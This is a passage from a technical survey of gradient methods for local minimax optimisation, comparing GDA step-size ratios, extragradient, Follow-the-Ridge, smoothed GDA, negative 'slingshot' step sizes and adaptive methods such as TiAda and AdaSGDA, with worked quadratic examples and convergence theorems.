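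Kim and Kim prove that a stationary point with an invertible full Hessian satisfies the refined necessary condition exactly when their method is stable there for all large enough τ. This holds for every η below 1/L, so s₀ and the lower limit on η are no longer needed. The table uses eigenvalues to compare the three methods on −x² + 2xy with η = 0.3.

| τ | GDA: iterations to double the distance | Extragradient: iterations to double the distance | Double-step method: iterations to halve the distance |
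|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 101 | 20 |
| 100 | 145 | 562 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 1,440 | 5,760 | 125 |

Nobody can compute the required ratio without knowing the solution, so Kim and Kim also let τ grow during the run, slightly more slowly than the square root of the iteration number. They prove that this version converges when it starts near the solution, if f has three continuous derivatives. They do not prove that it avoids strict non-minimax points, because the theorem they use for a fixed ratio does not cover an update that changes over time.

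### What second derivatives cannot decide

*Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?* (Chae, Kim and Kim, 2023) poses its title question as an open problem. A first-order method may use function values and gradients but not second derivatives. The stability theorems for extragradient and the double-step method do not answer the question, because the points they identify satisfy a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for being a solution.

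Compare

f(x, y) = x²/2 + xy − y⁴ and f(x, y) = x²/2 + xy + y⁴.

The origin is a local minimax point of the function with −y⁴ but not of the one with +y⁴, where y is at a minimum. Both functions have the same second derivatives at the origin. B is zero and S_res is empty for both, so the origin passes the refined necessary condition in each case. The multipliers of GDA, extragradient and the double-step method depend only on the second derivatives, so if one of these methods is linearly stable at the origin for −y⁴, it is also linearly stable there for +y⁴.

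Ordinary minimisation has a similar gap, but only where the Hessian is singular, as it is for x⁴ and −x⁴ at 0. An invertible Hessian determines whether a stationary point is a local minimum. In the min-max pair, the full Hessian is invertible, with determinant −1, but it does not determine whether the stationary point is a local minimax point. Kim and Kim point out that finding a local minimum is NP-hard in the worst case, so the goal in the standard theory of gradient descent is also only to reach points that satisfy a second-order necessary condition.

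The 2023 paper also questions the definition of a solution. Its example is −(a/2)x² + cxy with a > 0 and c ≠ 0, which includes −x² + 2xy. If y must stay between −1 and 1 and x may go beyond 2, the first player can make −x² + 2xy negative whatever y does, so the origin is not a global solution. Chae and colleagues think that a quadratic function with no global solution should have no local one either. (If y is unrestricted, the origin is a global solution, because for any other x the second player can make f arbitrarily large.)

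They suggest an alternative, the local restricted minimax point, in which y may change in response to x only within the range of B. The origin of −x² + 2xy does not qualify, since B = 0 and y cannot change. The necessary condition under this definition is that B is negative semidefinite and the whole matrix S is positive semidefinite. Where the full Hessian is invertible, extragradient is stable at such points for every η below 1/L. The narrower definition therefore suits the method better, but it may not suit the problem, because it would exclude solutions that depend on y moving in a flat direction in response to x.

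### Adding function comparisons

Hu and Simchi-Levi gave a partial answer under the original definition. They start from a lemma that applies to stationary points with an invertible full Hessian. If y⋆ is a local maximiser of f(x⋆, y), such a point is a calm local minimax point exactly when S_res is positive definite. Second derivatives therefore determine everything except whether y⋆ is a local maximiser, which can be tested by comparing function values.

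Their method first stabilises GDA with an auxiliary variable v, which has as many coordinates as y and follows it slowly:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (η/τ) ∂f/∂x(xₜ, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η[∂f/∂y(xₜ, yₜ) − s(yₜ − vₜ)]

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + (ηs/τ)(yₜ − vₜ),

with η = 1/(4L). Over short times v hardly moves, so the pull towards it gives f an extra downward curvature s in every y direction. At a fixed point v equals y and the pull vanishes, so the stationary points do not change.

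On −x² + 2xy, y now settles at v + 2x/s while x and v barely move. The gradient in x is then (4/s − 2)x + 2v. For s below 2, the curvature in x is therefore upward, which damps the slow oscillation between x and v. In general, a small s adds a large upward curvature, C₂C₂ᵀ/s, in every x direction that changes the slope of f along a flat y direction. The curvature in the remaining directions is that of S_res, so stability only requires S_res to be positive definite when s is small and τ is large.

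These updates alone would still converge to the wrong origin of x²/2 + xy + y⁴. So at each iteration the method also draws a random point within a distance ℓ of the new y. Holding the new x fixed, it switches to the random point if that raises f by more than the margin

ℓ √(Lℓ(|∇f| + s|y − v|)).

As the iterates approach the wrong origin, the margin shrinks to zero, but a random y can still raise f by about as much as the y⁴ term allows, so y eventually jumps away. At a distance d from a correct solution, and with ℓ small enough, a jump can raise f by at most an amount proportional to d, while the margin is proportional to √d. The method therefore rejects every jump once d is small.

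Without the margin, the method can fail to converge. Hu and Simchi-Levi tested it on the function xy with 2,000 iterations per run. With the margin, the method accepted no jumps and converged, but when they set the margin to zero, it accepted about half of the proposed jumps and kept moving around the solution.

### Restarts and the two guarantees

Suitable values of s, τ and ℓ depend on the unknown solution, so the method works through a series of trials. Trial j uses

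s = L/2ʲ,  ℓ = 1/2ʲ,  τ = 4ʲ.

Each trial starts with a small random displacement and continues as long as its steps shrink at a set geometric rate. If a step is too long, the method starts the next trial near the current point, with a weaker pull, shorter jumps and a ratio four times as large. After a set number of failures, it draws new starting points from a normal distribution around the original start and chooses j at random.

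Hu and Simchi-Levi prove two theorems, both of which assume a known bound L on the norm of the Hessian:

- **Local.** Suppose the full Hessian is invertible at a calm local minimax point. From every close enough start, the method reaches that point after finitely many restarts, whatever the random draws. Unless it stops there exactly, it converges at a geometric rate in the last trial.
- **Global.** Suppose the full Hessian is invertible at every stationary point and at least one calm local minimax point exists. From any start that is not itself stationary, the method converges to a calm local minimax point with probability one.

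Both theorems allow B to be singular, so they cover xy and −x² + 2xy. They exclude the crests of sin(x + y), where the full Hessian is singular, and −x² + 4xy³ − y⁶, whose solution is not calm either. The global assumption also rules out any function whose stationary points form a line or a surface. Over-parameterised networks often have such families of solutions, and they were one of the main reasons for studying singular B. Extragradient can handle some of these cases. Chae and colleagues show that it finds the line of solutions of x₁²/2 + x₂y₂ − (y₁ − y₃)²/2, although no single point on the line is linearly stable.

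The global theorem also relies heavily on random restarts, which eventually produce a starting point close enough to a solution for the local theorem to apply. In d dimensions, the chance that one draw lands within a small distance r of a given solution shrinks roughly like rᵈ, so finding such a point could take extremely long for a large model. Hu and Simchi-Levi give no bound on the number of iterations. They also leave open how to set the margin when gradients and function values are noisy, as they are in neural network training.

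Their experiments test the updates with fixed settings and no restarts. One test function is x²/2 + xy + p(y), where p is a bounded function that behaves like 50y⁴ near zero. They started 30 runs very close to the origin, which is the wrong point, and ran each for 300,000 iterations. Extragradient, the double-step method with a growing ratio, and their own method without the comparisons all approached the origin. With the comparisons, their method left the origin and approached a correct solution.

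A four-variable function combined this trap with a pair of variables in which the correct solution has B = 0 and downward curvature in x. In that pair, extragradient and the double-step method oscillated instead of converging. The double-step result does not contradict Kim and Kim's theorem, because at the step size used, 1/36, the eigenvalues imply that the solution becomes stable only once τ exceeds about 1,200. Under the experiment's schedule, τ reached only about 300 by the end of the run, and passing 1,200 would have taken about six million iterations.

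## Methods that replace the ratio or set it automatically

A method that updates x and y by the same rule behaves the same on a min-max problem and the corresponding max-min problem, so a method for finding local minimax points has to treat x and y differently. Unequal step sizes are only one way to do this. The table shows how several methods behave when x and y share one small step size. The origin is a local minimax point of the first function but not of the second.

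| Method | Difference from GDA | Converges to the origin of −x² + 2xy − y²/2 | Moves away from the origin of x² + 2xy + y²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | None | No | No |
| Momentum or optimistic steps | Each step also uses an earlier one | No | No |
| Alternating GDA | y responds to the new x | No | No |
| Repeated ascent | Three steps in y for each step in x | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-the-Ridge | A second-derivative correction to y | Yes | Yes |
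| Smoothed GDA | A slow copy of x holds x back | Yes | Yes |
| Slingshot steps | Step sizes change sign | Yes | No |

### Several ascent steps for each descent step

Suppose y takes k ascent steps of size h while x stays fixed, then x takes one descent step of size h. Let u and v be the displacements of x and y from a stationary point. Each ascent step changes v by h(Cᵀu + Bv), so k steps change it by kh(Cᵀu + Bv), apart from terms of order h². To leading order, the method is therefore GDA with η = kh and τ = k.

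With one x and one y, the two multipliers of a full round have the product

(1 − ah)(1 + bh)ᵏ ≈ 1 + (kb − a)h.

If a and b are both negative, this product is below 1 for small h when k > |a|/|b|, which is also the threshold for τ. For −x² + 2xy − y²/2 the threshold is 2, so three ascent steps are enough. Two also work, because the terms of order h cancel and the product becomes 1 − 3h² + 2h³, which is still below 1 for small h. This method needs k gradients in y for every step in x, whereas GDA with τ = k needs only one.

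In the extreme case, the method approximately maximises f over all y before each step in x. Jin and colleagues analysed this scheme without assuming that f is concave in y. At each x, a subroutine returns a y for which f(x, y) is within ε of φ(x), the maximum over all y. The method then takes a gradient step in x with that y held fixed.

Since φ may have kinks, their theorem uses a smoothed version, the minimum over x′ of φ(x′) + L|x′ − x|². Let L bound the curvature of f, let G bound the length of its gradient, and let Δ be the initial height of the smoothed φ above its minimum. After T steps of size γ/√T, the average squared gradient of the smoothed φ is at most

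2(Δ + LG²γ²)/(γ√T) + 4Lε.

So an error of ε in the maximisation adds at most 4Lε. The proof uses only the fact that φ(x′) is at least f(x′, y) for every x′, so the gradient at a near-maximising y gives a lower bound on φ everywhere, up to ε and a quadratic term. It does not require y to be near any particular maximiser.

Global maximisation can also succeed where no local minimax point exists. For f(x, y) = y² − 2xy on the square from −1 to 1, φ(x) = 1 + 2|x|. If y is maximised exactly at each step, x moves towards 0 from either side and then stays within one step of it. GDA started at (0, 1) keeps y at 1 and moves x to the edge, where φ is 3, compared with 1 at x = 0. However, finding a near-global maximum is NP-hard for general f, although about κ log(1/ε) ascent steps are enough if f is strongly concave in y.

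### Correcting y for the movement of x

When y is the best response r(x), the gradient in y is zero, so GDA moves x and leaves y where it was. As a result, y is no longer the best response. *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (Wang, Zhang and Ba, 2019) calls the curve y = r(x) a ridge and adds a term that keeps y on it.

The derivation takes one line. The best response has the derivative r′(x) = −B⁻¹Cᵀ, so when x moves by −(η/τ)∂f/∂x, r(x) moves by (η/τ)B⁻¹Cᵀ∂f/∂x to first order. Follow-the-Ridge adds this movement to the usual ascent step:

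xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (η/τ) ∂f/∂x

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η ∂f/∂y + (η/τ) B⁻¹Cᵀ ∂f/∂x,

with all derivatives evaluated at (xₜ, yₜ). The fixed points are still the stationary points of f, because a zero gradient in x removes the correction.

To find which of them attract the method, let w = v + B⁻¹Cᵀu, the distance of y from the ridge to first order. Substituting the two updates gives

new w = (I + ηB)w

new u = u − (η/τ)(Su + Cw).

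The gap w no longer depends on u, so the multipliers are exactly 1 + ην for the eigenvalues ν of B, and 1 − (η/τ)μ for the eigenvalues μ of S. This separation holds at every ratio, including τ = 1, whereas for GDA it holds only in the limit τ → ∞. If B is invertible, a stationary point is linearly stable for small enough steps exactly when B is negative definite and S is positive definite, which makes it a strict local minimax point.

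For example, f(x, y) = −3x² + 4xy − y² has B = −2 and S = 2 at the origin. With τ = 1, GDA multiplies displacements along its only eigenvector by 1 + 2η, while both multipliers of Follow-the-Ridge are 1 − 2η. With η = 1/2, Follow-the-Ridge goes from (1, 0) to (4, 8) and then to (0, 0). The first step moves x further from the solution, because descending the gradient in x can lead away from the solution when y is off the ridge. But that step also puts y exactly on the ridge, and the second step then reaches the origin.

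The ratio still affects speed. The step for x must be below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of S, which can be as large as (κ + 1)L, while the step for y must be below 2 divided by the largest curvature in y. If φ is sharply curved, x may therefore still need smaller steps than y, but because of that curvature rather than to let y keep up with x.

All the multipliers are real, so displacements do not rotate, and ordinary momentum works as it does in minimisation. Wang and colleagues prove that momentum reduces the iteration count from order K² to order K, where K is the largest curvature of f divided by the smallest eigenvalue found in either −B or S. The method's stability guarantee also holds if fixed positive definite matrices rescale the two gradients.

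The disadvantage is the need for second derivatives. If y has m variables, B has m² entries, which is too many to store for a large network. A program can avoid storing B by using Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as long to compute as a few gradients. It computes Cᵀ∂f/∂x with one such product and then solves a linear system in B by the conjugate gradient method, which needs one more product per iteration. *Understanding Minimax Optimization in Modern Machine Learning* (Zhang, 2021) states that obtaining the exact local rate takes m conjugate gradient iterations. Using fewer leaves an error in the correction.

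The correction is also undefined where B is singular. Because the eigenvalues of B change continuously, a run that starts where f curves upward in some y direction must pass close to a point where B is singular to reach a strict local minimax point, unless a step jumps over it. Wang and colleagues assume that B is invertible everywhere. If f has continuous second derivatives and the problem has no constraints, this assumption means that f curves downward in every y direction either everywhere or nowhere.

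*HessianFR* (2022) proposes a more efficient variant of Follow-the-Ridge, and *Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (2025) proposes using Follow-the-Ridge to train a quantum generative model.

Newton-type methods use second derivatives to improve speed as well. Zhang replaces the ascent step in y with the Newton step −B⁻¹∂f/∂y and, in a version that takes more computation, also multiplies the step in x by S⁻¹. Near a solution, convergence then no longer slows when f is nearly flat in some directions. But a Newton step goes towards any stationary point, including a minimum. On f = x² + y²/2, it takes y to 0 in one step, which minimizes f in y. The method must therefore start where f already curves downward in y.

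### Momentum and optimistic steps

Methods that use only gradients cannot apply such a correction, but they can use earlier gradients. Zhang and colleagues worked out exactly when the common ones converge near a stationary point. Let s = ηλ, where λ is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian J, which already includes the ratio τ. The following conditions must hold for every eigenvalue:

- **Momentum**, which adds θ times the previous move: |θ| < 1 and −2(1 − θ)²(1 + θ) Re s > (1 + θ²)|s|² − 2θ Re(s²).
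- **Optimistic gradient descent:** |s| < 1 and |s|²(3|s|² − 1) < 2(2|s|² − 1) Re s.

The right-hand side of the momentum condition is at least (1 − |θ|)²|s|², which is positive, so the left-hand side must be positive too. This requires Re s < 0, so momentum cannot stabilise a point that is unstable under the flow. Conversely, if all eigenvalues have negative real part, momentum converges for small enough η. Momentum therefore needs the same ratio τ* as GDA, and changes only the allowed step size and the speed.

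Optimistic steps allow an eigenvalue slightly to the right of the imaginary axis if it is nearly imaginary, because for small s their condition is approximately Re s < |s|²/2, as it is for extragradient. They still don't allow a positive real eigenvalue, because for real s between 0 and 1 the condition reduces to (1 − s)²(3s + 2) < 0, which is never true.

Zhang and colleagues also show that for any fixed pair of step sizes and any complex number, some quadratic function has a local minimax point where J has that number as an eigenvalue. So no fixed pair of step sizes makes these methods converge to every local minimax point. Optimistic, extragradient and momentum methods converge to a strict local minimax point once τ is large enough and η is small. Zhang and colleagues conclude that convergence to local minimax points requires two different step sizes. This is true of the gradient methods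 they analyse, but not of Follow-the-Ridge or repeated ascent.

### Alternating updates

Alternating updates with a shared step size cannot distinguish the original problem from the reversed one, in which y moves first, even though updating x and then computing the gradient in y at the new x seems to match the order of play. The half-steps run x, y, x, y for the original problem and y, x, y, x for the reversed one. These are the same half-steps shifted by one, so the same stationary points attract or repel both runs.

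It does shift the stability threshold slightly. With one x and one y, the two multipliers have the product (1 − ηa/τ)(1 + ηb). If a and b are negative, this is below 1 when

τ > |a|/|b| − η|a|,

so alternation lowers the threshold by η|a|. For −x² + 2xy − y²/2, the condition is τ > 2 − 2η, which is why alternating GDA with a shared step size diverges there when η is below 1/2. For −x² + 5xy − y², whose threshold is exactly 1, the shift is enough at every η below about 0.37, while simultaneous GDA with equal steps always spirals outwards.

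The same effect also lets points that are not local minimax attract GDA over a wider range of step sizes. For example, with a shared step size η, the origin of x² + 2xy + y²/2 attracts simultaneous GDA when η is below 1/2 and alternating GDA when η is below 2/3.

The advantage of alternation is clearer in bilinear problems. On xy, the product of the multipliers is exactly 1, so for moderate step sizes the iterates stay on a closed curve instead of spiralling outwards. Their average can then approach the solution even though the iterates do not. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) study games in which each player chooses probabilities for a finite list of actions. They measure the total amount the players could gain by deviating from their average strategies. If the game has an equilibrium that uses every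 action, this amount shrinks like 1/T after T steps of alternating GDA with a small constant step size.

For simultaneous GDA, the known rate is 1/√T. Nan and colleagues also computed worst cases numerically for more general bilinear problems, using the best step size for each run length up to 50. The results suggest the difference between the two rates is real. However, averaging does not carry over to neural networks, because the average of many weight vectors may not be a good model when f is neither convex in x nor concave in y.

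### A slow copy of x

Smoothed GDA keeps an extra variable z, which has as many coordinates as x and follows it slowly:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (η/τ)[∂f/∂x(xₜ, yₜ) + p(xₜ − zₜ)]

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η ∂f/∂y(xₜ₊₁, yₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + β(xₜ₊₁ − zₜ).

The pull towards z adds upward curvature p in every x direction. It leaves the stationary points unchanged, as in Hu and Simchi-Levi's method, where a similar variable follows y.

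With p = 3 and τ = 1, the method gives the right result for both functions in the table. For −x² + 2xy − y²/2 with z held fixed, the matrix of the flow in x and y has rows (−1, −2) and (2, −1) and eigenvalues −1 ± 2i, so x and y settle quickly at x = 3z/5 and y = 2x. Since x is closer to 0 than z is, z then moves towards 0 by a fraction 2β/5 of its value per iteration. For x² + 2xy + y²/2, the rows are (−5, −2) and (2, 1). The determinant is −1, so one eigenvalue is positive and the method moves away from the wrong point. The method still separates time scales, but between z and the pair (x, y) rather than between x and y.

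This arrangement improves the dependence on κ. With p = 2L and a ratio τ that does not depend on κ, the problem is strongly convex in x for fixed z. The variables x and y then need roughly κ iterations to converge, so β has to be of order 1/κ. The variable z descends a smoothed version of φ whose curvature is of order L, whereas φ itself can have curvature of order κL. The effective step size for z is β/p, or about 1/(κL), compared with 1/(κ²L) for x in GDA with τ of order κ².

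*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* compares the resulting bounds when f satisfies the PŁ condition in y. To find an x where the gradient of φ has norm at most ε, with noise of variance σ², the bounds have the following orders, up to logarithmic factors.

| Method | Evaluations without noise | Additional evaluations with noise |
|---|---|---|
| GDA with the best fixed ratio | κ²LΔ/ε² | κ⁴LΔσ²/ε⁴ |
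| Smoothed GDA with alternating updates | κLΔ/ε² | κ²LΔσ²/ε⁴ |

For κ = 100, the leading terms differ by a factor of 100 without noise and 10,000 with it. Yang and colleagues published the upper bounds for smoothed GDA in 2022. Pan and Li proved in 2026 that, under the PŁ condition, no method that uses only exact gradients can improve on order κ. If f is strongly concave in y, the known lower bound is of order √κ, so faster methods may exist. Smoothed GDA still requires knowing κ, because β depends on it.

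### Step sizes that change sign

GDA diverges on xy for every sequence of nonnegative step sizes except those that leave it circling or stop it from moving. One iteration with step sizes α for x and β for y multiplies areas in the plane by 1 + αβ, which is never below 1. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, by Shugart and Altschuler, gets around this by letting one player temporarily move the wrong way. In the first of two iterations, x uses the step size h and y uses −h. In the second, the signs are reversed. On xy this gives

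(x, y) → (x − hy, y − hx) → ((1 − h²)x, (1 − h²)y).

The movements of order h cancel, leaving a movement of order h² straight towards the solution. With h = 1/2, the point (1, −1) first moves out to (1.5, −1.5) and then in to (0.75, −0.75). Shugart and Altschuler call these "slingshot" steps. They prove that GDA fails on bilinear problems unless the step sizes vary over time, differ between the players and are sometimes negative.

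For bilinear problems with several variables, varying h from pair to pair gives the fastest rate that any first-order method can achieve. The results also cover unconstrained quadratic and other convex-concave problems. When the gradients are not linear, the simple schedule can fail, so a different pair of iterations replaces it. One player uses step sizes h and then 0, while the other uses −h and then h. A coin toss decides which player uses which sequence. For general convex-concave functions, the guarantee applies to the best iterate of the run, and in the other cases it applies to the last one.

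These problems do not test whether a method respects the order of play, since every stationary point of a convex-concave function is a solution for both orders. Outside this class, slingshot steps do not select the right points. For a quadratic f with full Hessian H, the two iterations of the simple schedule multiply a displacement by

(I + hH)(I − hH) = I − h²H².

If H is invertible, H² is positive definite, so for small h the method converges to the stationary point, whatever its type. It converges to the local minimax point of −x² + 2xy − y²/2, but also to the stationary point of x² + 2xy + y²/2, which is not a local minimax point.

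The coin-toss version has a similar limitation. On average over the coin toss, a pair of iterations equals one GDA step with the shared step size h/2, plus a movement of order h² that shortens the gradient. When h is small, the GDA step dominates, so wrong points that attract GDA with a shared step size still attract this version on average.

### Letting past gradients set the ratio

Optimisers such as AdaGrad and Adam compute step sizes from past gradients. AdaGrad divides the step by the square root of the sum of past squared gradients. Applying such a rule to x and y separately does not guarantee a suitable ratio, because neither step size is adjusted for the other player's progress. Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 that this approach can fail to converge unless the user has already chosen a good initial ratio.

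Xiang Li, Junchi Yang and Niao He proposed a remedy called TiAda in the same year. Let Vₓ and V_y be the running sums of the squared gradient lengths in x and in y. The two step sizes are

for x: ηₓ / max(Vₓ, V_y)^α,  for y: η_y / V_y^β,  with 0 < β < α < 1.

The ratio is therefore at least (η_y/ηₓ)·V_y^(α−β). If the ratio is too small, y lags behind its best response and the gradient in y stays large, so V_y keeps growing and the ratio rises with it. Once y tracks its best response and its gradient shrinks, the ratio levels off, so the user does not have to know κ to set it.

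This safety costs some speed. For functions that are strongly concave in y, with noisy gradients, the average gradient of φ after T iterations is of order

T^(−(1−α)/2) + T^(−β/2).

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, this is T^(−0.2), compared with T^(−0.25) for GDA with well-chosen step sizes. Moving both exponents towards 1/2 improves the rate but makes the ratio respond more slowly.

*Orthogonal Updates for the Win* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed AdaSGDA, which aims for the faster rate. It treats the weights as matrices and changes the direction of each step as well as its length. It averages recent gradients into a matrix and replaces that matrix with the nearest one whose singular values all equal 1. The update then has the same size in every direction it affects, instead of being dominated by a few. The Muon optimiser, which developers use to train language models, works the same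 way.

The step lengths depend on running totals mₓ and m_y, each the square root of a sum of squared gradient lengths, with each iteration's contribution capped. The step length for y is proportional to the current gradient length in y divided by m_y. The step length for x is proportional to the current gradient length in x divided by the larger of mₓ and m_y, so large gradients in y shorten the steps in x, as in TiAda. Both step lengths also have a lower limit.

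Zhai and colleagues prove a rate of T^(−1/4) without using κ to set the steps, but the adaptive rule never takes effect under the theorem's settings. The theorem sets the lower limits to T^(−3/4) for x and T^(−1/2) for y. The adaptive lengths can't exceed T^(−7/8) and T^(−5/8), because the current gradient is included in the total that divides it, so the lower limits apply at every iteration. The theorem in effect describes constant steps with a ratio of T^(1/4), which is about 32 for a run of a million iterations and 100 for 100 million. The user doesn't need κ because the ratio will be large enough if the run is long enough, as with the older schedules in which the ratio grows during training.

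The theorem also requires each gradient to be averaged over at least T^(1/4) samples. The rate in terms of the number of samples N is then N^(−1/5), the same as TiAda's with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on these batch sizes and on choosing the length of the run in advance, and they leave the removal of both requirements to future work. In their experiments, AdaSGDA was more accurate than the other methods in robust image classification and scored higher on image quality when training WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It was also much less sensitive to the initial step size.
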